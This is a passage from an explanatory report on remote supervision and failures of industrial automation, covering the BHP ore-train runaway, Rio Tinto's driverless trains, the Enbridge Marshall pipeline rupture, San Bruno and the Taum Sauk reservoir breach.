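The international standard ISO 17757 covers the safety of autonomous earth-moving machines. The group that wrote the Western Australian code held a joint workshop with the ISO committee in 2014, while the standard was in development, to keep the two documents consistent. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous mobile mining plant*, a guideline for mines in New South Wales, takes its definition of autonomous mode from the standard's 2019 edition. The guideline also warns that losing sensory awareness of a machine makes it harder to identify developing problems quickly. A supervisor in an office has to rely on sensors to detect hot brakes or a failing tyre, which a driver may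 smell or feel.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is more specific about remote supervision. It requires a remote supervisor to have an adequate view before starting a machine. Under that rule, anyone restarting the truck at Goonyella from a distance would have needed to see the excavator. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a truck that resumes its last command by itself, since no supervisor has ordered it to start.

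Australian officials have preferred to leave such details to the mines. Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector in Western Australia, told a conference that a risk-based approach would allow autonomous systems to keep developing. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union wants Queensland's law updated, and argues that no vehicle should operate while a mine worker is on the ground in the area. His rule would have prevented both truck incidents if the system could detect that people had left their vehicles. O'Loughlin favours "zero entry mining", which removes people from the pit. In each incident an operator was outside a cab because of the outage, so a mine could avoid this danger if it could recover and load its trucks without sending anyone into the pit. That will be hard until manufacturers can automate the excavator.

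The Western Australian code doesn't apply to remote operations centres or to trains, even though trains are among the largest machines that companies supervise from Perth, the state capital.

### The BHP runaway of November 2018

BHP's ore trains had drivers, but train controllers in Perth managed their movements. Early on 5 November 2018, a loaded train rolled away without its driver and travelled about 91 kilometres before the controllers derailed it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for more than three years and published its findings in *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022).

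The train was 2.9 kilometres long and weighed about 42,500 tonnes. It had two locomotives at the front, followed by 134 wagons, two more locomotives and another 134 wagons. Like most freight trains, it had an air brake. A pipe of compressed air ran along the train, and the wagons' brakes came on when the pressure fell. This design is fail-safe because a broken pipe lets the air out, which applies the brakes.

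BHP had added an electronic system that sent brake commands along a cable, so all the wagons braked at the same moment. This shortened the stopping distance and reduced the forces between wagons. The air pipe stayed full while the electronic brakes were on. The old air brake remained as a backup, but it would come on only if someone or something released the air from the pipe.

At 3.38 am a cable connector between two wagons disconnected. It was one of 12 connectors of a new type that BHP was testing. The electronic system lost the signal and applied the emergency brakes, and the train stopped about two minutes later on a downhill slope. The controller told the driver to secure the train with handbrakes, which meant climbing down and applying them wagon by wagon in the dark.

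The driver left the cab without first moving the brake handle to its emergency position, which would have emptied the air pipe. The ATSB found that BHP's procedure included this step but relied heavily on drivers remembering it, and that BHP had not clearly explained to them why it mattered.

The electronic brakes behind the broken connector now depended on batteries in the wagons. BHP's equipment followed an American railway standard under which each wagon's control unit switches off an hour after it loses power and contact with the locomotive, to save the battery. When the unit switches off, it releases its brake, leaving only the air brake to hold the wagon. The air pipe was still full, so the air brake was not on.

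| Brake | What kept it on | State after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic, ahead of the broken connector | Command from the front locomotive | On |
| Electronic, behind the broken connector | Batteries in the wagons | Released |
| Air brake on the wagons | An empty air pipe | Never applied, because the pipe was full |
| Front locomotives' own brake | Air pressure on the locomotives | On |
| Handbrakes | A mechanical lock on each wagon | On for most of the first 134 wagons |

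At 4.38 am the driver heard air escaping and felt the train lurch. A maintenance crew should have been applying handbrakes from the other end, but had started on the wrong train, an empty one on the next track. The ATSB thought that after several night shifts the driver was probably tired enough for it to affect performance, but did not conclude that fatigue contributed to the runaway.

The lost signal stopped the train as intended, just as it had stopped the trucks. But the stopped train was safe for only an hour, and neither the driver nor the controllers acted as if they had a deadline. BHP could not say how long the batteries would last on average, but the ATSB understood it to be much longer than an hour. A timer therefore released the brakes while the wagons probably still had the power to hold them.

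The locomotives also carried automatic train protection, which checks a train's speed and position and requests braking if the train exceeds a limit. It detected the rollaway and requested braking. But with the electronic brakes in use, the request could only go to the electronic system, which had already applied all the brakes it could still reach. The train protection could not release the air from the pipe. BHP had introduced the electronic brakes and changed the train protection largely as separate projects, and had not identified how the two would interact in this kind of fault.

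### How controllers in Perth stopped the train

A driver on the next track reported at 4.44 am that the train was moving. The train's own driver made an emergency call two minutes later, after slipping on the ballast and knocking the radio off its channel. The controllers had already set a signal ahead to red, which would normally have made the train protection system apply the brakes, but the train passed the signal at about 80 km/h.

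The controllers told the drivers of three other trains to stop, climb down and move to a safe place. The runaway reached 162 km/h on a line where the limit for loaded trains was 60. It crossed a road at about 128 km/h and passed one of the three stopped trains at about 130. At 5.20 am the controllers set the points at two crossovers so that the train would switch tracks too fast and derail. Six minutes later it reached the first crossover at 144 km/h. The derailment destroyed 245 wagons, two locomotives and about 2 kilometres of track, but nobody was hurt.

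When a BHP iron ore train ran away in the Pilbara, the control centre was about 1,500 kilometres away, according to The New Daily's *Handbrakes applied to wrong BHP iron ore train before Pilbara runaway derailment* (2019). The controllers could see where the runaway and the other trains were, and could choose where to derail it. The driver and the maintenance crew could do nothing once the train had left. Of the Australian cases, this one provides the strongest evidence for keeping some authority off site.

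It is also a case of unplanned sole authority. From about 4.40 am, nothing on the train could bring it to a safe state, and only the controllers in Perth could still act. They used a dedicated radio system to command the track equipment and call the drivers, so if it had failed, they could not have set the points or warned the other drivers. At the speed at which it derailed, the train was about 50 minutes from Port Hedland, the port at the end of the line.

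The link was more dependable here than it would be for a pressure trip, for several reasons. The runaway lasted 46 minutes, so a short outage would probably have made no difference. The fault was in a cable between two wagons and did not affect the radio. The command that worked went to the points beside the track, which could derail the train whatever state its brakes were in. Setting the signal to red had failed because it relied on those brakes.

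BHP's main procedural change gave the remote controllers another role. After an emergency brake application, a driver must now list the actions taken on a form and confirm them with train control before leaving the cab. The controller can't move the brake handle, but can ask whether the driver has. The ATSB recorded the train protection problem separately. It was satisfied that BHP's response had reduced the risk, and it closed the issue (ATSB, 2022).

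### Rio Tinto's driverless trains

Rio Tinto has gone further than BHP and, according to Mining & Quarry World, has run about 50 driverless trains in the Pilbara since 2019. Software called AutoHaul drives them while controllers in Perth supervise. A loaded ore train is too heavy to stop quickly for something its sensors detect at the last moment, so its safety depends mainly on signalling that keeps the track ahead clear. In 2024, a Rio Tinto spokesman defended the railway's safety by citing the signalling, AutoHaul and the company's operating procedures.

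Driverless trains have derailed several times. One derailed in September 2022 after leaving the Gudai-Darri mine, another in June 2023, and an empty one in February 2024. Mining & Quarry World reported that none of the derailments it covered had caused an injury or had a known connection with automation. Trains with drivers also have accidents. In March 2024 a BHP driver ran into the back of a stationary ore train at low speed. ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) says the driver had been stressed and waking often during rest periods.

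A collision on 13 May 2024 raises the most serious question about remote authority. Shortly after midnight, a driverless train ran into stationary loaded wagons about 80 kilometres from Karratha. The impact involved 22 wagons and three locomotives (Reuters, *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia*, 2024), but nobody was hurt.

The Mining and Energy Union blames AutoHaul for disabling the first train by applying too much power and pulling out a coupling. According to the union's account in Australian Mining Review's *Mining giant’s safety systems ‘catastrophically failed’ says industry*, controllers then sent an "on-site" override to the wrong train, a loaded driverless one to the south, even though a supervisor had to check and approve the command first. Rio Tinto had introduced the override after an earlier collision to make it safer to bring recovery locomotives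 up to a disabled train. Six workers attending the disabled train got clear moments before the collision.

Rio Tinto said nobody was nearby. The rail safety regulator's first statement, quoted in Mining Magazine's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation*, also differs from the union's account. The regulator described the moving train as a recovery train that had hit the train it was sent to help, and said early enquiries would focus on the signalling. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) cites a newspaper report that the company suspended the override during the investigation. The union took the suspension as a tacit admission, but a cautious company might have suspended the override whatever the cause.

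The ATSB has not produced a report that could settle the matter. *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reported that the ATSB did not follow up the collision but the rail regulator was still investigating. The ATSB had also declined to investigate the 2022 derailment, according to *Authority investigates driverless vehicle accident* in Australian Mining Review. Driverless ore trains therefore lack a public investigation as detailed as the ATSB's into the BHP runaway.

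If the union's account is right, the link to the train worked but carried a command that should never have gone to it, so a second radio channel would not have helped. The supervisor's approval did not help either, perhaps because the supervisor was working from the same screens as the controller. The union also says the override was for trains with a driver aboard and was not normally used in autonomous operation. If so, the train's own computer could have been a better check than a second person in Perth, because it could have automatically rejected the override when there was no driver on the train.

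## Pipelines operated from distant control rooms

For decades, companies have run pumps and valves at mostly empty sites from distant control rooms. The controllers in Perth understood what was happening when BHP's train ran away and used their link well, but pipeline controllers have sometimes misunderstood the data they received over a working link. In July 2010 an oil pipeline burst at Marshall, Michigan, and its controllers in Edmonton, Canada, did not find out for 17 hours, during which they restarted it twice.

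### How a control room detects a leak

A pipeline controller is the person on shift who watches the SCADA screens, which show pressures, flow rates and valve positions along the line. Some controllers operate the equipment themselves, while others send staff to do it, according to the Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2009). At Enbridge, which owned the Marshall line, controllers in Edmonton started and stopped the pumps and could stop a line whenever they thought safety required it. Pump stations could also shut down automatically.

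Control room staff cannot see a leak, so they have to infer it from a drop in pressure near the break and from more oil entering the line than leaving it. Enbridge's leak-detection software calculated the expected flow and pressure in each section, compared them with the instrument readings, and raised an alarm if too much oil was missing. A large leak set off a 5-minute alarm, and smaller ones set off 20-minute or 2-hour alarms.

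Small leaks take longer to detect because meters are never exact. Suppose the meters on a section can disagree by 2,000 gallons over two hours without a leak. A leak of 1,000 gallons a minute reaches that amount in two minutes, but one of 20 gallons a minute takes 100 minutes.

The method is much less reliable when the pipe is not full. If the pressure falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid, which engineers call column separation. Oil pumped into the line then fills the gap instead of coming out at the far end, so a controller sees low pressure and missing oil, just as in a rupture. The controller can tell the two apart by continuing to pump, since a gap eventually fills and the pressure recovers, but if the pipe has burst, continued pumping spills more oil.

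### The rupture at Marshall

*Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs a pipeline accident from control room recordings, data and interviews. The line ran about 470 kilometres from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. On Sunday 25 July 2010, a controller was stopping it for a planned ten-hour pause. At 5.58 pm it burst near the Marshall pump station, where cracks had grown in corroded steel.

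The station shut itself down at once, and three alarms reached Edmonton within seconds. By 6.03 pm there were several more, including a 5-minute leak alarm. Two minutes later the analyst responsible for the leak software told the controller that column separation had caused the leak alarm. The alarm soon cleared, but only because the oil had stopped flowing. Its clearing reassured the controllers, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

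Enbridge's procedure required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff after three or more signs of a leak. The line was already stopping, so the important omission was not calling field staff. When the next shift took over at about 8 pm, nobody told its shift lead about the leak alarm, and Enbridge did not require a written handover.

The new shift restarted the line at 4.04 am, and a leak alarm appeared eight minutes later. Under the approved procedure, a controller who could not restore the liquid column within 10 minutes had to shut down the line. Field staff then had to look for a leak before a supervisor could allow another start. The shift instead followed a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill a known gap in the column, and pumped for about an hour.

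The controller told the Sarnia terminal that the line must have drained during the pause, "or else I'm leaking." Oil was entering at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. Under another Enbridge procedure, staff were to treat a shortfall of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

After the shutdown, the analyst on duty called the alarm false, and the on-call supervisor decided that the shift should try another restart. The Sarnia operator was incredulous. The second restart lasted from 7.20 to 7.52 am. Pressure downstream of the Marshall station had been 486 pounds per square inch (psi) just before the rupture, but it never rose above 4 psi during this restart.

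A controller on the third shift reviewed the data and noticed the sudden fall in pressure the previous evening. At 10.16 am a shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought this was unnecessary because someone would have noticed a rupture. He was content for the Edmonton control room to restart the line. Residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell since 9.25 the previous evening.

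At 11.17 am a worker from a local gas utility called the control room in Edmonton to report oil in a creek. A minute later, the controllers closed remote valves on both sides of the break. By 11.41 an Enbridge employee based in Marshall had confirmed the oil on the ground. This suggests the company could have had someone check the site within half an hour of asking, at least on a weekday morning.

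The pipeline released an estimated 843,444 gallons, about 3.2 million litres. The NTSB calculated that Enbridge had pumped in 683,436 gallons, or 81% of the total, during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

### Why the staff believed the wrong explanation

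One valve had lost communication before the first restart, and the controller had lowered pressure settings upstream in case the valve was closed. Otherwise, the Edmonton control room received the data it needed, including a correct leak alarm within about five minutes of the rupture. Enbridge's emergency plan had assumed that staff would recognise a leak and close the valves in 8 minutes.

Almost all leak alarms were false, which helps explain the mistake. In 2010 the leak analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. One analyst told investigators that column separation accounted for about three in five of these calls.

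On this line, though, Enbridge had recorded only three leak alarms from column separation, all in the previous year and none near Marshall. The ground there is fairly flat, which makes column separation less likely. The controllers could have checked both facts in Edmonton before restarting the pipeline, but did not.

Enbridge had made this mistake before, in 1991, when staff in the same control room blamed column separation and faulty instruments for the signs of a rupture in Minnesota and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. The company introduced its 10-minute limit because of that spill, but one controller said that by 2010 staff were used to exceeding it.

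The NTSB put much of the blame on how the control room worked as a team. The leak analyst's job was to judge whether the software was working properly, but the analyst on the second shift also proposed a cause and a remedy, and more senior people deferred to the analyst. The three shifts also did not check the problem independently, because the third started from the second's explanation and its leak analyst was the person who had first diagnosed column separation.

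### A view of the whole line

Defenders of central control rooms can reply that a local crew would see only one station on the line. This is a good argument at Marshall, where the missing oil showed up only when someone compared the amount that went in at Griffith with the amount that came out at Sarnia. A crew at the Marshall station could have read zero pressure on a gauge, but low pressure would not have been surprising during a planned shutdown.

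People near the break also misjudged it. Firefighters searched for natural gas on the first evening, using detectors that probably could not pick up the oil except at very close range. They found nothing and left, and emergency dispatchers told later callers that someone had already investigated. The regional manager in Chicago, though closer to Marshall than the staff in Edmonton, argued against sending anybody.

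The reply supports giving the control room authority to run and stop the line, but it is less convincing about restarts. A worker can look for oil on the ground without knowing the flow at Sarnia, and can settle whether the line is leaking when the instruments leave that unclear. The NTSB concluded that the two restarts might not have happened if the firefighters had found the break and called Enbridge. Enbridge's approved procedure already gave field staff this role, but nothing prevented the control room from starting the pumps without their report.

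### Why people miss faults in automation

Automated systems usually leave people to monitor the equipment and to take over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automation makes both jobs harder. Bainbridge cites vigilance research published in 1950 to show that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working properly, which is unlikely after a long period without trouble. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

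Taking over control is difficult because skills fade without practice, and because good decisions depend on knowing what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring must act on much less information, usually when something has already gone wrong and the work needs more skill than normal.

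Computer assistance can make performance worse. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work.

Marshall fits this account only partly. The controllers noticed the alarms promptly but overruled the automation, which was right. A better fit is Bainbridge's point that more reliable automation gives people less practice in dealing with failures, so operators of the best systems may need the most training. Many Enbridge controllers had encountered a leak only in annual simulator exercises, and the simulator did not reproduce the leak-detection software's alarms.

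Faster and more reliable computers have not removed these problems, according to *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology. A later journal article, also called *Ironies of Automation*, points out that taking people out of a system does not remove human error, since people still design and maintain it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating human variability mainly as a liability, and argues that few safety measures would work without it. Events at Marshall illustrate both views. Staff departed from the approved procedure and pumped for an hour, but a controller who questioned the accepted explanation found the fall in pressure that others had missed.

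Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and manual shutdown only where shutdown can wait several minutes while someone works out what is wrong. Stopping the pumps on an oil pipeline is fairly simple, though it delays deliveries. Software could have enforced Enbridge's 10-minute limit without determining whether the cause was a gap or a rupture.

The two restarts released about 7,500 gallons a minute on average. At that rate, a 10-minute limit on the first restart would have cut its release to about 75,000 gallons. If the line had then stayed shut until someone inspected it, the total spill would have been, by a rough estimate, about 235,000 gallons, a little over a quarter of the actual amount.

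### US rules for control rooms

The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) published rules for pipeline control rooms in December 2009, seven months before the Marshall spill, but companies did not have to implement them until 2011 and 2012. The version for oil and other hazardous liquids, in the eCFR's *Control room management*, addresses several of the weaknesses at Enbridge. Each company must define what its controllers may decide and who may overrule them. It must also have a method for recording shift changes, identify false and disabled safety alarms every month, and check each year that controllers have enough time to analyse alarms and respond.

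Controllers must also train with the people they would work with in an emergency. The NTSB recommended team training after the Marshall spill, and the rules made it compulsory from January 2018. As of the government's August 2026 update to its online text, the rules had not changed since the January 2017 amendment.

Companies must also prepare for losing the control system. They must test any backup SCADA system and an internal communication plan for operating the pipeline safely by hand, each at least once a calendar year and at intervals of no more than 15 months.

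This requirement reflects the need for a way to operate a pipeline without its distant control room. Someone must be able to reach the pumps and valves and know how to use them. But the rule refers to testing the communication plan, and does not expressly require crews to practise running the line by hand. A company might test its telephone numbers every year and still find in a real outage that its field staff were out of practice.

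### San Bruno and the time taken to close valves

A Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) natural gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, on 9 September 2010. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. Firefighters arrived within about two minutes, but PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas, according to the NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011). The line had no remote-controlled or automatic shut-off valves, so workers had to close valves by hand. Limitations in PG&E's SCADA system also delayed staff in locating the break.

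| Type of valve | Who or what closes it | Does closing it need the link? | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-operated | A worker at the valve | No, though the worker must first hear of the break | Recognising the break and travelling to the valve |
| Remote-controlled | A controller | Yes | Recognising the break |
| Automatic shut-off | A device at the valve that reacts to pressure or flow | No | Very little, but it may close by mistake |

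A PG&E manager testified that control room staff needed about 15 minutes to work out what had happened, and would have needed about 15 more to shut off the gas with remote or automatic valves, ABC7 reported. Stopping the gas would then have taken about 30 minutes instead of 95. An automatic valve that detected the rupture could also have avoided much of the first 15 minutes.

The broadcaster also reported an industry claim that most damage in gas pipeline accidents occurs in the first 30 seconds. If so, even an automatic valve may do little to protect people near the break. But the NTSB found that the slow shutdown at San Bruno worsened the property damage and increased the danger to residents and emergency workers.

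A lost signal played a part in the explosion. NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2010) describes how, before the accident, PG&E was working on a backup power supply at a terminal about 63 kilometres away. A regulating valve lost its signal and opened fully, as designed, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The pressure rose until a local protective valve, which needed no electronic signal, held it to about 386 psi. That was within the 400 psi PG&E considered allowable, but it was too high for the pipe, which had a defective weld dating from 1956 and burst.

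### The 2022 valve rule

In April 2022, PHMSA introduced a rule on rupture-mitigation valves for most new and entirely replaced onshore gas transmission and hazardous liquid pipelines at least 6 inches (15 centimetres) in diameter. According to PHMSA's summary, companies must fit these pipelines with remote-controlled valves, automatic shut-off valves or equivalent technology, and must call the emergency services when they learn of a possible rupture. The rule therefore lets companies choose whether a distant controller or local equipment has the power to isolate a break.

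The valves must close within 30 minutes of the company identifying a rupture, unless it has shown that closing them would harm public safety. At Marshall, Enbridge closed its valves a minute after the telephone call alerting it to the rupture, so it would have met this limit even though the pipeline had ruptured 17 hours earlier. The rule also sets minimum standards for detecting ruptures, and Marshall suggests that these matter more than the closing time.

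The rule would have required new valves on San Bruno's 1956 pipe only if PG&E had replaced it. NTSB had recommended remote or automatic valves in populated and other high-risk areas, and not only on new lines.

PHMSA (2024) amended the rule in June 2024 after a federal appeals court decision, and proposed further changes in April 2026. Companies currently have 14 days after putting a new or replaced section into service to make its valves operational. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) would extend this to 90 days. Gas industry groups had called the 14-day deadline "disproportionately burdensome", and PHMSA agreed that bad weather and connecting valves to SCADA could make it hard to meet.

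The proposal would allow a pipeline section to carry oil or gas for up to 76 more days without a working rupture-mitigation valve. PHMSA expects most companies to have the valve working sooner and sees no harm to safety. It estimates that the change would save the whole industry $20,877 a year. This low figure suggests that few companies may need the extra time, but also that the proposal would relieve only a small burden.

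Other proposals from April 2026 would let companies patrol pipeline routes with drones or satellites, and let operators of liquid pipelines choose how often to inspect valves, with up to 15 months between inspections, according to the law firm Beatty & Wozniak. Remote patrols might find a leak sooner if they were more frequent. Longer gaps between valve inspections are harder to justify on safety grounds, because a valve stuck open won't stop the oil, whether a distant controller or a device beside it sends the command.

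## The Taum Sauk reservoir failure

Enbridge's controllers at Marshall misread data that was mostly correct. At the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri, the automatic controls on site and the operators in a distant control room both relied on incorrect data. Early on 14 December 2005, the plant's pumps overfilled a mountaintop reservoir. Water ran over the wall until the wall gave way, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes.

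The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the dam, sent a team of its own staff, who wrote the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006). It also appointed three independent engineers, Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, whose *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006) gives their view of the technical causes.

### A reservoir with no overflow

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant that opened in 1963. At night it used spare electricity to pump water from a lower reservoir to an upper one, and by day the water ran back down through the same machines to generate power. To form the upper reservoir, the builders levelled the top of Proffit Mountain and piled the rock into a ring about 2 kilometres around. A concrete wall 3 metres high stood on top of the rock, and the owner, AmerenUE, routinely stored water against it.

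No river flows into the upper reservoir, so the designers did not give it a spillway, the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. They relied on level controls to switch off the pumps.

A dispatcher in St. Louis decided when to pump and generate. Operators at AmerenUE's Osage plant, at another lake, started and stopped the machines over a microwave link. Equipment at Taum Sauk could also stop the pumps automatically. Plant and security staff were on duty from 7 am to 6.30 pm, and the superintendent lived on site, but pumping usually ran from about 10 pm until 5 or 6 am. The reservoir therefore tended to reach its highest level when nobody was on duty there.

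### Why the sensors read low

AmerenUE replaced the level instruments in autumn 2004, when it lined the reservoir with plastic to stop leaks. The new system had three pressure sensors near the bottom, inside a plastic pipe that ran down the inner slope. The controller used the pressure to calculate the depth of water above a sensor, then added that depth to the sensor's known height to get the water level. If a sensor under 29 metres of water moves up by 1.2 metres, it has only 27.8 metres above it, and a controller that assumes the sensor has not moved will report a level 1.2 metres too low.

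The company did not want to put bolts through the new liner, so it tied the pipes to two steel cables fixed only at the top and bottom of the slope. The fastenings failed and the pipes bowed sideways, probably under the force of the water coming in from the pumps. The sensors hung on wires attached at the top of the wall, so the bowing pipes pulled them upwards. Hendron and colleagues judged the new arrangement worse than every earlier one at the plant.

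AmerenUE had also reduced the margin for error. Its old gauge had sunk about 30 centimetres along with the wall, so the reservoir had been that much lower than the company believed. When new instruments corrected this, the company kept the same nominal level, which raised the water to within 30 centimetres of the wall's lowest point. The company also stopped lowering the reservoir in winter, which it had done to guard against ice from leaks. The old winter settings stopped all pumps when the water was about 2.1 metres below the wall's lowest point, which would have left room for the error in December 2005.

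### The backup probes

The plant had a separate backup for this kind of fault. Two metal probes hung near the top of the wall, one slightly above the other, and water touching a probe completed a circuit. At first, either probe could stop the pumps. The probes used a different method from the pressure sensors and were wired to two separate controllers, so as designed they had much of the independence that process-plant standards require.

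The probes were useless because they hung too high. The wall had settled unevenly over 40 years and stood about 30 centimetres higher at the probes than at its lowest point.

| Level | Height relative to the wall's lowest point |
|---|---|
| Probes as installed, November 2004 | 30 cm and 24 cm below |
| Probes as staff found them, September 2005 | 13 cm and 21 cm above |
| Water level on the operators' screens when the last pump stopped | 100 cm below |
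| Estimated true water level at its peak | About 21 cm above |

Thirty-three of the wall's panels were lower than the upper probe, although both probes looked safe relative to the wall beside them, at 18 and 10 centimetres below its top. AmerenUE had surveyed the lowest panel in November 2004, about a week before it put the reservoir back into service. Investigators could not establish who had raised the probes to their final height, or when.

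The company had also changed the logic. After a probe stopped a pump in November 2004, a contractor added a one-minute delay so that waves would not cause unwanted stops. In February 2005 he changed the program again so that the pumps would stop only when both probes were wet. He could not remember why, but thought he had done it to match the low-level probes, which had been changed the same way to prevent false stops. A fault in either probe could then disable the backup. However, if one controller stopped communicating, the probe on the other could stop the pumps alone, so a broken connection could have given better protection than a working one.

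The logic probably mattered that night. FERC estimated that the water rose well above the lower probe, so under the original rule that probe would have stopped the last pump. Water would already have been running over the lowest panels, but it would barely have reached the top of the section that collapsed, so the dam might have survived. Hendron and colleagues put more weight on the height of the probes, which is reasonable because a backup should stop the pumps before any water goes over.

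The probes worked when AmerenUE tested them by lowering them into the water, and again when investigators tested them after the collapse. These tests showed that a wet probe would send a signal, but not that water would reach the probes before the top of the wall. FERC found no formal procedure for testing changes to the program. The person who made a change decided how much to test it. One change, in September 2005, contained a misspelt label that stopped one pump from responding to the probes, although that pump had shut down before the water reached them.

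### Warnings from September to December

On 25 September 2005, workers saw the remnants of Hurricane Rita blow waves over the wall. One went to the powerhouse, telephoned Osage and told the operator to start generating, which would lower the water. The operator checked with the superintendent first. The generator started at 11.03 am, between half an hour and an hour after the worker saw the waves. The control system showed the reservoir at its normal full level, and the backup probes sent no signal.

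Two days later, the superintendent noticed wet patches on the wall. He and a colleague climbed on top of their vehicle to look over it and found the water about 10 centimetres from the top. They removed one sensor from the average and added a 12-centimetre correction to the others. In early October, staff found the bent pipes and realised the sensors were reading low. They lowered the cut-off for the last pump by 60 centimetres, to 91 centimetres below the wall's lowest point. This would have been enough if the sensors had stayed where they were, but by December the error had grown to about 1.2 metres.

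In an internal email of 7 October, an employee pointed out that the lower probe should have detected the high water on 27 September. The employee offered to lower the probes, but said the company had chosen their height to prevent nuisance stops from waves. The company left the probes where they were. A diver had said the pipes could be straightened, and AmerenUE had the materials by late November, but it scheduled the repair for the spring. Until then, staff compared the display with the actual water level once a week. The company did not tell the regulator about the waves, the damaged pipes or the changes to the controls until investigators discovered them after the collapse.

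### The night of the collapse

Both pumps were running at 11.20 pm on 13 December when the displayed level suddenly fell by about 45 centimetres. Over the next 20 minutes it rose about a third as much as normal. The sensors had probably moved again. The system recorded these readings but had no alarm for a drop in the displayed level while both pumps were running.

One pump stopped automatically at about 4.40 am. At 5.15 am the Osage operator, on instructions from St. Louis, stopped the other by hand just before its automatic cut-off would have done so. The screen showed the water a metre below the lowest point of the wall when it was already pouring over. The wall began to fail at almost the same moment.

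The falling water had washed away rock at the foot of the wall, and once panels gave way the breach grew to about 200 metres wide. The reservoir released about 5.3 million cubic metres (1.4 billion US gallons) of water. The peak flow was about nine times what the company's emergency plan had assumed. The Osage operator recorded abnormal readings at 5.38 am and telephoned the superintendent two minutes later, when the reservoir was almost empty. At 5.41 am the emergency services received a call about water on a nearby road. The dispatcher asked the sheriff whether the call was part of AmerenUE's annual emergency drill, which was scheduled for that day.

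The flood destroyed the house of the superintendent of Johnson's Shut-Ins State Park, with his family of five inside. It carried his wife and three children up to 400 metres. The children went to hospital in critical condition with hypothermia and breathing problems, but all recovered. The water also trapped drivers on the roofs of their vehicles. Nobody died, largely because few people visit the park before dawn in December. The lower reservoir caught most of the flood because the pumps had nearly emptied it overnight.

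### What could have caught the error

The reservoir failure required three things to go wrong together. The automatic stop failed because its sensors had moved and its backup was positioned too high. The remote operators could not correct the problem because their screens showed the average reading from the same displaced sensors. Nobody was at the reservoir wall to see the water level.

The microwave link worked throughout, so a second link would only have carried the same wrong reading. Giving the on-site controller more authority would not have helped either, because it would have kept pumping. A human or automatic supervisor can act as a check on a controller only if it has another source of information about what is happening.

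The plant already had a pressure gauge in the powerhouse that could show the reservoir level when the machines were idle. At 5.50 am on 13 December, nearly a day before the collapse, it read about 1.3 metres higher than the reservoir sensors. The gauge was less accurate than the sensors were meant to be, and their readings had diverged in summer as the water warmed, so an alarm triggered by any disagreement might have sounded for months. But the readings had agreed closely the previous winter, so a gap of this size in December was a strong warning.

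The operators could also have compared the amount of water pumped with the level reading, much as leak-detection software compares the oil entering and leaving a pipeline. FERC later used pump data and the powerhouse gauge to calculate that the reservoir became full at about 4.55 am. There were nearly six hours in which even a simple alarm for an implausible rate of rise could have prompted someone to investigate. The alarm would not have shown the true level, but an operator could have stopped the pumps and waited for daylight.

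It is less certain that a person on site would have prevented the collapse. The powerhouse is in a canyon, connected to the reservoir by about 2 kilometres of shaft and tunnel, so someone there would have had to rely on instruments too. Someone at the wall would have been looking for water in the dark, in light snow and rain, along a 2-kilometre ring. They would also have had little time, since FERC estimated that water ran over the wall for about 21 minutes before the wall failed, and one of Hendron and colleagues' calculations suggests about 8 minutes. The response in September took at least half an hour, so a watchman would have needed a stop button at the wall or an operator willing to stop the pumps without asking anyone else.

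Checking the displayed water level against the marks on the reservoir liner once a day, in daylight, would have been much cheaper than a night watchman. AmerenUE had painted the marks in 2004, and anyone who made this check on 13 December would probably have found an error of more than a metre. A camera pointed at the marks would have let the Osage operators do this remotely, if someone had lit the marks and told the operators to look. For the last few minutes, a probe just below the top of the lowest panel would have been better than either, because it could have stopped the pump without anyone watching.

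A spillway would have worked even if every sensor had been wrong. Hendron and colleagues concluded that a spillway large enough for the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure. They also mention Cabin Creek, a Colorado pumped-storage dam from the same period that had no spillway either. Its pumps overfilled it too, but it survived, in large part because its builders had used cleaner, well-compacted rock and a gentler slope.

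### Who was to blame, and what followed

Paul Rizzo, an engineer hired by AmerenUE, blamed the failure on poor design, poor construction materials and badly maintained instruments, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Poor design, materials to blame for reservoir failure* (2006). Hendron and colleagues agreed that the dam was weak but treated this as secondary, because it had stood for 42 years and failed when water went over it. Courthouse News reported that Missouri's Public Service Commission blamed management, particularly for failing to repair faulty instruments. The commission also found that the company's plants lacked overall direction and that crucial information was not shared, according to Water Power Magazine.

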